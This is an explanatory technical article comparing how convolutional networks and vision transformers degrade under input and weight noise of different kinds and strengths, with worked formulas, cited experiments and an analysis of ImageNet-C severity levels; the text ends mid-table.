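# How convolutional and transformer vision models degrade under different kinds and strengths of noise

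## What does it mean for a vision model to be robust to noise?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, mostly either convolutional networks (CNNs), the standard design of the 2010s, or vision transformers (ViTs), which came into wide use after 2020. Both lose accuracy when random noise disturbs the picture or the stored numbers the network computes with. A classifier's robustness to noise is the degree to which it keeps giving correct labels as the noise gets stronger.

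A classifier f(x, w) predicts a label for an image x, a long list of pixel values, using weights w, the millions of numbers fixed by training. The correct label is y. An input perturbation changes only the image, replacing x with x + δ, and a weight perturbation changes only the weights, replacing w with w + ε. Both δ and ε are random, each drawn from a noise distribution such as a Gaussian, and the severity sets how large a typical draw is. The distribution of δ may depend on the image, and that of ε on the weights. Clean accuracy is the accuracy with neither perturbation.

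### How the two families process an image

A convolutional network applies small learned filters at every position of the image. The usual example is ResNet, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* by He, Zhang and colleagues (2015). Its first layer, the stem, has 64 filters, each a 7×7 grid of weights. The network lays each filter over a region of the image, multiplies every pixel by the corresponding weight, adds up the products, moves the filter two pixels along and repeats. This turns a 224×224 image into 64 feature maps of 112×112. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 window and halves the width and height of each map again. A long stack of convolutions follows, mostly with 3×3 filters, and shortcut connections add the input of each block to its output. Finally, average pooling reduces every map to its mean, and the last layer turns the means into one score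 per class.

Batch normalisation follows each convolution and shifts and rescales the values to a standard range. At test time it uses averages stored during training. If noise changes the typical size of the values inside the network, the stored averages no longer match those values.

The ViT that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* does without this machinery. It cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap, so a 224×224 image gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Its stem is the patch embedding, a learned matrix that turns the 768 numbers in a patch (16 × 16 pixels in three colours) into a feature vector. The network adds a code for each patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. Each layer then has two steps. The first, attention, gives every vector a weighted average of information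 from all the others, with weights computed from the vectors themselves, so information can cross the whole image in one layer. The second step passes each vector separately through a small two-layer network, the MLP. Layer normalisation precedes both steps and computes its mean and spread from the current vector, whereas batch normalisation uses stored values. The network predicts the label from the class token.

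The two stems are more alike than they look, because the patch embedding is itself a convolution whose filter moves a whole patch at a time, as Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. The deeper layers differ more. Every layer of a CNN has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn most of this from data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), without strong regularisation, were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and that the deficit disappeared with 14 to 300 million training images. Comparing a published CNN with a published ViT therefore often means comparing two training sets as well.

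### Accuracy under noise, and the degradation curve

A single noisy image proves little, since another draw of the noise might have left the label intact. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to corruptions as an average: the probability of a correct label over test images and over the corruptions that might befall them. For one type of input noise at severity s, this becomes

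A(s) = P[ f(x + δ, w) = y ],

where both the test image and the draw of δ are random. For weight noise, f(x, w + ε) takes the place of f(x + δ, w). A(0) is the clean accuracy, and the graph of A(s) against s is the degradation curve.

Estimating A(s) takes more test runs when the noise is in the weights than when it is in the images. With input noise, every image gets its own draw, so one pass through ImageNet's 50,000 validation images averages over 50,000 draws. At an accuracy of 60%, the random error from the draws is about 0.2 percentage points at most. With weight noise, a single draw of ε changes the network for every image, so one pass gives a precise accuracy for one damaged network but doesn't show how much accuracy varies between draws. Experimenters therefore have to repeat the whole test with fresh draws, and the number of repeats varies widely. *On the Robustness of Convolutional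 Neural Networks* (Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman, 2017) averages three to five draws per point on its curves. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues, 2019) uses 100 test runs on each of ten separately trained networks, and *Sustainable Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Non-Volatile Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2025) uses 200 runs. With only three draws, a gap of one or two percentage points between architectures is weak evidence of a real difference unless the spread between draws is even smaller.

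An invented example shows why one point on the curve is not enough. Suppose two classifiers have these accuracies, in percent:

| Severity | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 82 | 76 |
| 1 | 79 | 74 |
| 2 | 68 | 68 |
| 3 | 45 | 58 |
| 4 | 20 | 41 |

A is better by five points at severity 1, the two models tie at severity 2, and B is better by thirteen points at severity 3. Three testers who each tried only one severity would reach different conclusions, all correct for the severity they tested. A is the right choice for a camera used in daylight and B for one used at night, but a tester needs the whole curve to see this.

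Such reversals occur in real models. In *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet with and without Gaussian noise. A small ViT with 16-pixel patches and 384×384 images fell from 81.12% to 56.59%. A medium-sized ViT with 32-pixel patches and 224×224 images, trained with the same recipe on the same data, started lower, at 74.90%, but fell only to 58.44%. Both are transformers, so a reversal can occur within a single model family. With only one noise strength tested, each model's curve has two points, too few to tell where the curves cross.

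A third model from the same measurements shows that "robust" is ambiguous. The small ViT with 16-pixel patches, this time at 224×224, fell from 78.84% to 59.22% accuracy under noise. It beats the 32-pixel model on noisy images by 0.78 points, but it lost 19.62 points to noise, compared with 16.46 for the 32-pixel model. The small ViT is therefore the more robust of the two if robustness means accuracy under noise, but not if it means a small loss of accuracy. Kim and colleagues score models by their change of rank among the 1,174, which rewards a small loss. The 32-pixel model gained 506 places by that score, partly because it started so low, at rank 1,075.

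A small loss of accuracy under noise is hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, because a useless model can also have a small loss. A program that labels every picture "tabby cat" loses no accuracy under any noise, but it is right only once in a thousand times. It would also score perfectly on another measure that Hendrycks and Dietterich define, the probability that the label stays the same under a small perturbation, whether or not the label was correct.

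### Random noise and worst-case noise

Much of the literature on robustness is about adversarial perturbations. An attacker finds these by searching all changes δ below a given size for one that makes the classifier fail. Random noise involves no search, and a model's robustness to it is very different from its robustness to adversarial perturbations.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much larger random noise must be than an adversarial perturbation to change an image's label. Suppose that an image is a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each pixel value, and that a flat boundary separates the images with one label from those with another. Let r be the shortest distance from the image to the boundary. An adversarial perturbation follows this shortest path, so it needs a length of only r. A random direction is almost perpendicular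 to that path when d is large, so a random step of length t moves the image only about t/√d towards the boundary. Random noise must therefore be about √d times as large as the adversarial perturbation to change the label. For a 224×224 colour image, d = 150,528, so the factor is about 400. This is why a model can still label a visibly grainy photograph correctly, even though a change too faint to see can make it choose the wrong label.

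The boundaries of real networks are curved, and Fawzi and colleagues prove the same scaling only where the curvature is small. Their experiments support it indirectly. They restricted the attacker to a random subspace of m dimensions, where the theory predicts that the attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times the minimum. The measured averages came within 10% of this prediction for m down to a hundredth of d. All the networks in that test were CNNs, so it does not establish that the boundaries of ViTs are equally flat. By the same formula, an attacker restricted to a random subspace with a hundredth of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the minimum, which is much smaller than wholly random noise would have to be.

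The same distinction applies to errors in a model's weights. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) separates random hardware faults from deliberate bit flips. It cites earlier work in which an attacker cut accuracy by up to 99% by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory cells to disturb the targeted ones. That figure doesn't measure how much the same number of accidental flips would reduce accuracy.

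### Noise in the test and noise in the training

Adding noise during training usually makes a network more tolerant of it. Joshi and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the weights of a 32-layer ResNet during training and again during testing, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. They varied the two amounts separately and found that, for a given amount of test noise, the most accurate network was generally one trained with about the same amount. With matched noise of up to 5% of the largest weight in each layer, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the noise-free 93.87%. On ImageNet, a 34-layer ResNet with noise in all layers lost more than half a point even at about 1.2% noise.

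Each of these experiments kept the architecture fixed, so training alone can change a degradation curve substantially. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in their benchmark, ImageNet-C, and ask anyone who does so to disclose it. The benchmark applies 15 synthetic corruptions to ImageNet pictures, each at five strengths. They permit training on other distortions, including uniform noise, so two models trained within these guidelines can still have been exposed to very different amounts of noise.

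### Where the perturbations come from

Images first pick up noise in the camera, where random variation in the number of photons produces shot noise and the sensor's amplifier adds noise of its own. Both matter most in low light (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*). Bit errors can cause impulse noise, in which single pixels take extreme values. JPEG compression adds artefacts when the camera or a website saves the file. These artefacts are not strictly random, since the same picture at the same quality setting always yields the same ones, but their effect on accuracy is again an average across many pictures and settings. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six current large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edit,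 including JPEG compression. The models were generally not robust, and one consequence was lower classification accuracy.

Weight noise comes from the hardware a network runs on, most clearly in analog in-memory computing. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of tiny memory devices, feeds in the image features as voltages and reads the weighted sums as currents. This saves the energy of moving weights between memory and processor. But the conductances are always slightly off, because writing them is inexact, reading them fluctuates, and they drift over time. Joshi and colleagues put the error at 1 to 10% of the intended value for existing technologies and model it as Gaussian.

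Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, simulated such a chip. A 50-layer ResNet that had not been retrained for the hardware had an ImageNet error of 23.9% in ordinary arithmetic, 32.5% after an hour on the chip and 38.2% after a year. Errors in the weights cause only part of this loss. The simulation also includes noise and rounding where signals enter and leave each memory array, and Rasch and colleagues conclude that these do more harm than the weight errors. Accuracy on analog hardware is therefore a poor measure of accuracy under weight noise alone. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), for example, an unmodified ViT in simulation reached 44.4% accuracy after one day when the converters that digitise the output had 8 bits of precision,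 but only 4.0% with 4 bits.

Digital chips damage weights differently, by flipping stored bits. Lowering the supply voltage of on-chip memory saves energy but exponentially increases the rate of bit errors, according to *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021). The usual model gives every bit the same probability of flipping, called the bit error rate. Unlike Gaussian noise, bit flips leave most weights exactly unchanged, but a flip in the most significant bit moves a weight by about half of its whole range, as *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) explains. Radiation, voltage noise and timing violations also cause temporary bit flips. *AFarePart* (2025) distinguishes flips in the stored weights from flips in the intermediate values the network computes, which fit neither x + δ nor w + ε. Some memory cells also become permanently stuck at one value.

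Modeling hardware faults as independent bit flips is also a simplification. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million simulator hours of fault injection on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most networks. Single-bit flips accounted for a minority of the corrupted values, and the errors recurred at regular intervals across the output.

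## Does the shape of the noise distribution matter when its strength is equal?

Two kinds of noise can have the same standard deviation even if one changes every pixel slightly and the other turns a few pixels black or white and leaves the rest alone. This difference should hardly matter to a classifier that adds up evidence from many pixels, because the sum of many small random changes is nearly Gaussian whatever each change looks like. Shape matters more when a few pixels decide the label, when the noise depends on the image, or when neighbouring pixels share the same noise. The size of these effects in real networks is less clear, because published comparisons often change the strength of the noise along with its shape.

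### Six distributions on one scale

Let x be the brightness of a pixel in one colour channel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let x′ be its brightness after the noise. The table gives the root mean square (RMS) of the change x′ − x, which is the square root of the average squared change, and the noise setting that makes the RMS 0.1 for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5). The RMS equals the standard deviation when the noise leaves the average brightness unchanged.

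| Noise | Formula | RMS change | Setting for 0.1 on mid-grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | x′ = x + n, n normal with standard deviation σ | σ | σ = 0.1 |
| Uniform | x′ = x + n, n anywhere from −a to a with equal probability | a/√3 | a = 0.173 |
| Laplace | x′ = x + n, n Laplace with scale b | b√2 | b = 0.071 |
| Shot (Poisson) | x′ = k/λ, k a Poisson count with mean λx | √(x/λ) | λ = 50 |
| Speckle | x′ = x + xn, n normal with standard deviation s | sx | s = 0.2 |
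| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) | x′ = 0 or 1, each with probability p/2; otherwise x′ = x | √(p(¼ + (x − ½)²)) | p = 0.04 |

The Laplace density is proportional to e^(−|n|/b), so it has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. In the shot-noise formula, λ is the average number of photons that a white pixel collects. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) write in *A Comparison for Anti-noise Robustness of Deep Learning Classification Methods* that uniform noise approximates the error from rounding brightness to a fixed set of levels, and that speckle arises in imaging with reflected coherent waves. They describe speckle as following a gamma distribution, but the table's version uses a Gaussian multiplier, so the same name can refer to different formulas.

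At these settings, the distributions differ most in their rare large changes. Uniform noise never changes a mid-grey pixel by more than 0.173. Gaussian noise changes 0.27% of such pixels by more than 0.3, and Laplace noise changes 1.4% by more than 0.3. Impulse noise changes 4% of them, each by exactly 0.5. The order reverses for the median change, which is 0.087 for uniform noise, 0.067 for Gaussian, 0.049 for Laplace and zero for impulse.

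For three of the six noises, the match depends on pixel brightness, which varies across real pictures. Impulse noise with p = 0.04 has an RMS size of 0.1 on a mid-grey pixel but 0.141 on a black or white one. On a white pixel, shot noise with λ = 50 also reaches 0.141 and speckle with s = 0.2 reaches 0.2, while neither changes a black pixel. An experimenter can instead match the average squared change over a whole picture. For impulse noise, this requires p = σ²/(¼ + q), where q is the picture's average value of (x − ½)². A picture of only black and white pixels then gets p = 0.02, half the mid-grey setting.

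### Why a linear classifier responds mainly to strength

A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and chooses the label based on whether the total is positive. The list of weights is v, and ‖v‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The margin is how far the clean image's total is from zero.

Adding noise δ changes the total by v₁δ₁ + v₂δ₂ + … + v_dδ_d. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the variances of the terms add up to σ²‖v‖². The standard deviation of the shift is therefore σ‖v‖. When many terms contribute and none dominates, the central limit theorem makes the shift nearly Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each δ. The label flips if the shift exceeds the margin in the wrong direction, so

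P(flip) ≈ Φ(−margin/(σ‖v‖)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Only the standard deviation of the noise appears in this formula.

Suppose that 10,000 pixel values each have a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Then ‖v‖ = 1. With a margin of 0.3 and σ = 0.1, the flip probability is Φ(−3), or 0.13%. Doubling σ raises it to Φ(−1.5), or 6.7%, about fifty times as much. Changing the shape while keeping σ at 0.1 makes almost no difference. But if a single mid-grey pixel with a weight of 1 decides the label, ‖v‖ and the margin can be the same and the shape matters a great deal:

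| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | Flip probability, 10,000 pixel values | Flip probability, one pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.13% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| Laplace | 0.13% | 0.72% |
| Impulse | 0.13% | 2.0% |

How many pixels must be summed before the noise looks Gaussian depends on its distribution. Excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's, is −1.2 for uniform noise, 3 for Laplace noise and 22 for impulse noise with p = 0.04 on mid-grey. Summing N independent, equally weighted terms divides the excess kurtosis by N. A filter in ResNet's stem sums 147 pixel values (7 × 7 in three colours), which would reduce the excess kurtosis of impulse noise to 0.15. A ViT's patch embedding sums 768, which would reduce it to 0.03. Trained filters don't weight all their inputs equally, so the real figures are higher, but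 much of the difference in shape can still disappear in the first layer of either kind of network.

The margin divided by ‖v‖ is r, the distance from the image to the decision boundary, so the flip probability is Φ(−r/σ). A given flip probability therefore requires a fixed ratio of σ to r. Since the total length of the noise is about σ√d, the length needed for that flip probability is roughly proportional to r√d, which agrees with the √d factor between random and worst-case noise.

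### From linear classifiers to deep networks

A deep network is not linear, but the same formula should hold if its decision boundary is nearly flat around the image. The theory began with linear classifiers, for which *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) separated robustness to random noise from robustness to adversarial perturbations. The 2016 theorem by Fawzi and colleagues also covers curved boundaries. It measures curvature at a point on the boundary by the size of the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. A smaller ball means greater curvature.

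The theorem allows the boundary very little curvature when the noise is wholly random. If an attacker can search a random subspace of m dimensions, the permitted curvature shrinks at least as fast as m/d, and wholly random noise has m = 1. Fawzi and colleagues estimated curvature from two-dimensional slices through real boundaries and found that it met the condition when m was a thousandth of d, which is still about 150 dimensions for a 224×224 colour image. Even if the boundary is perfectly flat, the guarantee for a single random direction is loose. For one pair of classes, the theorem gives a 90% probability that the noise length needed to cross the boundary is between about 0.3 and 33 times r√d. The upper end is so high because a random direction can run almost parallel to the boundary.

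That theorem treats all directions as equally likely, which is equivalent to Gaussian noise with its length held fixed, so it cannot compare shapes. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended it to a family of shapes in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They draw the noise uniformly from an ℓp ball, the set of all δ for which |δ₁|^p + … + |δ_d|^p is at most 1, then scale it up. With p = ∞ the ball is a cube, and every pixel gets independent uniform noise. In high dimensions, p = 2 gives nearly Gaussian noise and p = 1 nearly Laplace noise. The paper presents p = 1 as a model of salt-and-pepper noise, but the resemblance is loose because Laplace noise changes almost every pixel.

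Their theorem concerns the smallest scale R at which at least a fraction ε of draws changes the label. It compares R with r_p, the smallest perturbation that changes the label when size is measured in the same ℓp norm. For a linear classifier the ratio is

R/r_p ≈ constant × d^(1/p) × ‖v‖_p′/‖v‖, with 1/p + 1/p′ = 1,

where ‖v‖_p′ is the ℓp′ norm of the weights, and upper and lower bounds that depend on ε take the place of an exact constant. The formula looks as if the shape mattered a great deal. But r_p is the margin divided by ‖v‖_p′, so that norm cancels and leaves R ≈ constant × d^(1/p) × r. The standard deviation per pixel is proportional to R/d^(1/p). For every p, then, the standard deviation needed to change the label is a constant times r, as in the linear derivation. The constants may differ between shapes, so the theorem leaves room for a moderate effect. For a curved boundary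 that lies between two parallel planes near the image, the bounds widen according to the gap between the planes.

The ratio R/r_p, by contrast, depends on the weights for every p except 2. If the weights point in a random direction, the ratio is of order √d for every p above 1, but if the classifier uses only one pixel, it is of order d^(1/p). For p = ∞, where size means the largest change to any pixel, this second ratio is about 1, because an attacker gains nothing by coordinating changes to pixels that the classifier ignores.

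Franceschi and colleagues first tested the prediction on a linear classifier that separates the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 with 84% accuracy. For 1,000 test images and a range of values of p, they searched for the scale at which 1.5% of draws changed the label, then fitted a single constant to the results. The same constant gave accurate predictions for VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN, on 200 ImageNet images. At p = 2, the predicted noise length is 0.51 times r√d, close to the 0.46 from the Φ formula. This is good evidence that one distance governs the response to several shapes of noise, but only for a CNN and for noise that rarely changes the label. Benchmarks often use noise strong enough to make many images fail, and a boundary that is flat near an image may curve farther away.

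### Where equal strength is not enough

Clipping, the most common complication, limits noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. On a black pixel, it reduces the RMS size of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to 0.071, and the noise then brightens the pixel by 0.040 on average. The average shift is 0.043 for uniform noise, 0.035 for Laplace noise and 0.020 for impulse noise with p = 0.04. Unlike random changes, these shifts add up across pixels when the weights have the same sign. If the 10,000 weights in the earlier example are all positive and the image is black, clipped Gaussian noise raises the total by 4, with a random spread of only 0.06. If half the weights are negative, the average shift cancels. File formats also alter noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich save ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so the images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression artefacts.

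Shot noise and speckle depend on brightness, so each pixel has its own standard deviation σᵢ. The variance of the shift becomes the sum of vᵢ²σᵢ², and the damage depends on whether the influential pixels are bright. Franceschi and colleagues tested an extreme case of this on VGG-19 by adding Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels, with the same total variance across 30,000 ImageNet images. They predicted that 15% of draws would change the label at a noise length between ½ and 2 times r√d, and the results mostly fell in that range. For some images with large white areas, the required noise exceeded the upper limit. They suggest this is likely because white pixels often belong to the background, so their link to the label is not random.

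Spatial correlation can matter far more than the shape of the distribution. If every pixel receives the same random change, as when a lamp flickers, the weighted sum of the pixels shifts by that change multiplied by the sum of the weights. With 10,000 weights of +0.01 and σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the shift is 10, compared with 0.1 for independent noise. If half the weights are +0.01 and half are −0.01, it is zero. For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, the variance of the shift is vᵀΣv, where v is the vector of weights, and the second main theorem of Franceschi and colleagues depends on this quantity. Resizing a picture can create correlation by accident. If an experimenter adds noise to a 32×32 picture and then enlarges it to 224×224, each draw covers a block of about 7×7 pixels. For a filter with equal weights over such a block, the noise in the output is seven times as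 large as it would be if the 49 pixels were independent. Correlation also changes the noise's frequency content, and parts of a network can differ in their sensitivity to each frequency.

Finally, some operations take a maximum instead of a sum. If nine mid-grey pixels have independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, their maximum rises on average by 0.149 under Gaussian noise, 0.139 under uniform noise and 0.083 under impulse noise. Impulse noise leaves the maximum unchanged about five times out of six and otherwise raises it to 1. ResNet's max pooling takes the maximum over 3×3 windows, but it comes after the first convolution, which mixes many pixels, so the differences there are probably smaller.

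### What experiments show

The ImageNet-C results of Hendrycks and Dietterich cover Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. For each noise, a network's score is its total error over five strengths divided by that of AlexNet, an early CNN, on the same pictures. The division removes much of the effect of one noise being stronger than another. The 50-layer ResNet-50 scores 80% on Gaussian noise, 82% on shot noise and 83% on impulse noise. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and none of the other six CNNs has scores that differ by more than six points across the three noises. All three noises also rank the networks in the same order. The shape of the noise therefore hardly mattered for choosing between these CNNs, but the comparison includes no transformers.

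Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a ViT of 86 million parameters that uses 16×16-pixel patches. HOLE is a method for visualising how a network's internal features group images by class, and the noise test is one of its applications. Both networks classify CIFAR-10 pictures. The noise test uses 200 of them, 20 from each class. Accuracy is in percent:

| Noise | Stated strength | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
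|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.5 | 96.0 |
| Uniform | none | 76.0 | 93.0 |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.1 | 63.0 | 91.5 |
| Speckle | none | 59.0 | 94.5 |
| Shot | none | 10.0 | 89.5 |
| Impulse | p = 0.10 | 10.0 | 62.0 |

Impulse noise appears to be uniquely harmful to the ViT. Athreya and Rosen point out that it changes only 10% of the pixels and suggest that abrupt, high-contrast changes are especially disruptive to the features a transformer learns. But the two noises with stated strengths are not equally strong. At p = 0.10, impulse noise has an RMS size of 0.158 on mid-grey pixels and up to 0.224 on black or white ones. If σ = 0.1 refers to the 0–1 scale, as seems likely, its average squared change is 2.5 to 5 times that of the Gaussian noise.

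Under the linear formula, noise of standard deviation 0.1 changes the label of an image at a distance r = 0.2 from the boundary in 2.3% of draws. Noise of 0.158 changes it in 10%, and noise of 0.224 in 19%, so the failure rate rises by a factor of about four to eight. The ViT's loss of accuracy rose by a factor of 7.6, from 4.5 points under Gaussian noise to 34 under impulse noise. This doesn't prove that strength explains the result, since nobody measured the distances for this network, but a difference in strength could produce a jump that large without any special effect of shape. Gaussian noise can also do comparable damage to the same ViT. On CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C, its accuracy under Gaussian noise fell from 88.7% at the weakest level to 68.3% at the strongest.

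The shot noise results are harder to explain by strength alone. Shot noise lowered the ViT's accuracy by only two points more than Gaussian noise did, but it lowered the ResNet's by 53 points more, to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. If only strength mattered, the ViT's result would suggest that the shot noise was slightly stronger than the Gaussian noise, and a slight increase would be unlikely to reduce the ResNet to chance. The ResNet may be unusually sensitive to noise that grows with brightness, or the shot noise may also have changed the images' overall brightness. The study's formula replaces x with a Poisson count of mean λx and, as written, does not divide the count by λ, so any λ other than 1 would change the brightness. The strength of the noise also depends on the pixel scale. With λ = 1, the noise on a mid-grey pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.04 on the 0–1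 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 255 when the noise is applied, but about 0.7 if they run from 0 to 1. Without λ and the pixel scale, the result cannot separate these explanations.

The smaller differences in the table may be chance. Each accuracy was measured on 200 pictures, so one picture changes it by half a percentage point, and the standard error is about 2 points at 90% accuracy and 3.5 points at 60%. Speckle did less damage than Gaussian noise to the ViT and more to the ResNet, but the difference was six pictures for one model and eight for the other. The results also depend on which pictures are used, since the ViT's clean accuracy ranged from 95% to 98% over ten sets of 200.

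The two networks can be compared under each kind of noise even if the kinds differ in strength, provided that both networks received the same noise. The ViT was more accurate than the ResNet in all five cases, by 17 to 79.5 points, compared with 6.5 points on clean pictures. The scores alone are not enough to attribute this advantage to the ViT's architecture, because these two models were also trained differently. Athreya and Rosen fine-tuned the ResNet on 15,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and the ViT on 5,000, after pretraining the ViT on ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the usual ImageNet.

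Chen and colleagues also used noises of unmatched strength when they compared CNNs and transformers on microscope images of sperm cells and impurities. Their Gaussian noise has a variance of 0.01 or 0.05 (a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.22), and in two of the four settings it also has a mean of 0.2, which brightens the whole picture. They list uniform noise with a variance of 1. On a 0–1 scale, its standard deviation would be ten times that of their weakest Gaussian noise, enough to obscure the picture. Ranking the noises by their effect on accuracy would therefore mostly rank them by strength.

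To test shape alone, an experiment would scale each type of noise to produce the same RMS change in each image, measured after clipping and resizing, and repeat the comparison at several strengths. If the accuracy curves for the different noises then coincided for either a CNN or a ViT but not both, the network whose curves differed would be responding to more than the strength of the noise.

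## What does a severity level measure, and how should it be set?

In most benchmarks, a severity level is a position in a list of settings. "Gaussian noise, level 3" refers to the third value of σ on the list. The level alone doesn't show how far the noisy image is from the original, how hard it would be for a person to recognise, or how it compares with level 3 of another corruption. The choice of settings also affects where a degradation curve looks steep and which of two models looks better when results are averaged across levels.

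### The levels of ImageNet-C

The five levels of an ImageNet-C corruption can range from "negligible to pulverizing", as Hendrycks and Dietterich put it. The settings are in the benchmark's code. YAMLE, a machine-learning library with an adapted copy of that code, has these values for noise on pictures more than 64 pixels wide:

| Level | Gaussian, σ | Shot, λ | Impulse, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 60 | 0.03 |
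| 2 | 0.12 | 25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 12 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.27 |

Here σ is a standard deviation on the 0–1 scale, λ is a photon count, and p is the share of pixel values changed. The Gaussian σ grows by a factor of about 1.5 at each step. The impulse levels are closer together because the RMS change is proportional to √p, so it grows by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4 at each step.

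The settings also depend on image size. For 32×32 images, the size used in CIFAR-10, YAMLE sets the Gaussian σ to 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 for levels 1 to 5, so level 5 on a small image is weaker than level 2 on a large one. Lower settings make sense for small images because a network has fewer pixels over which to average out the noise. But the amount of noise at level 5 is very different on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

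### Three measures of distortion

Researchers can measure how strong a level is by comparing each distorted picture with its clean original. The simplest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, which is the RMS change on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = −20 log₁₀(RMS),

in decibels (dB), for pixel values from 0 to 1. An RMS change of 0.1 gives 20 dB. Halving the change adds 6 dB, so a lower PSNR means a stronger distortion. PSNR ignores how the changes are arranged in the picture.

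Structural similarity, SSIM, compares small windows at the same position in the two pictures. Let μₓ and μᵧ be the mean brightness of the window in each picture, σₓ² and σᵧ² the variances, and σₓᵧ the covariance. Then

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

The terms with means compare brightness, and the terms with variances compare contrast and pattern. The constants, usually C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 on the 0–1 scale, keep the ratio stable in dark or flat windows. The score for a picture is the average over its windows. Identical pictures score 1, so 1 − SSIM rises with distortion.

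LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares network features instead of pixels. A pretrained network processes both pictures. At several layers, the method scales the feature vector at each position to length 1 and takes the weighted squared difference between the two pictures, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It then averages over positions and sums over layers. LPIPS is zero for identical pictures and rises with distortion. The usual networks are CNNs such as AlexNet. This is a drawback when comparing CNNs with transformers, because the severity scale then depends on what a CNN responds to.

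### How strong the levels really are

*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) applied all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and four extra ones to 5,000 photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset, and measured PSNR at every severity level. The table compares these PSNR values, in dB, with the value that σ alone would give for Gaussian noise.

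| Level | −20 log₁₀(σ) | Gaussian, measured | Shot, measured | Impulse, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 22.3 | 22.1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 18.4 | 19.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 14.9 | 15.8 | 15.6 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 10.4 |

Because of clipping, the measured Gaussian noise is weaker than its σ implies, by 0.4 dB at level 1 and 2.2 dB at level 5. At level 5 (σ = 0.38), the PSNR after clipping would be 10.0 dB for an entirely mid-grey picture and 11.5 dB for a picture of only black and white pixels. The measured 10.6 dB lies between the two, as expected for ordinary photographs. Clipping removes about 9% of the average squared change at level 1 and 40% at level 5, so the actual RMS change grows by a factor of only 3.9 from level 1 to level 5, compared with 4.75 for σ.

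The table's settings for impulse noise are also consistent with the PSNR measurements. With q = 0.084, the earlier formula for average squared change, p(¼ + q), reproduces all five measured values to within 0.1 dB.

By the same measurements, ImageNet-C allows a fair comparison of noise shapes at level 5, where the three noises differ by less than 0.2 dB in average squared change. The comparison is less fair at level 1, where impulse noise has 1.7 times the average squared change of Gaussian noise.

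Corruptions of different kinds are much less comparable. JPEG compression at level 5 has a PSNR of 24.4 dB, which makes it weaker by this measure than Gaussian noise at level 1. Even within one corruption, a higher level is not always a stronger one. For elastic transform, which bends and shifts the picture, the values are:

| Level | PSNR (dB) | 1 − SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.4 | 0.099 | 0.424 |
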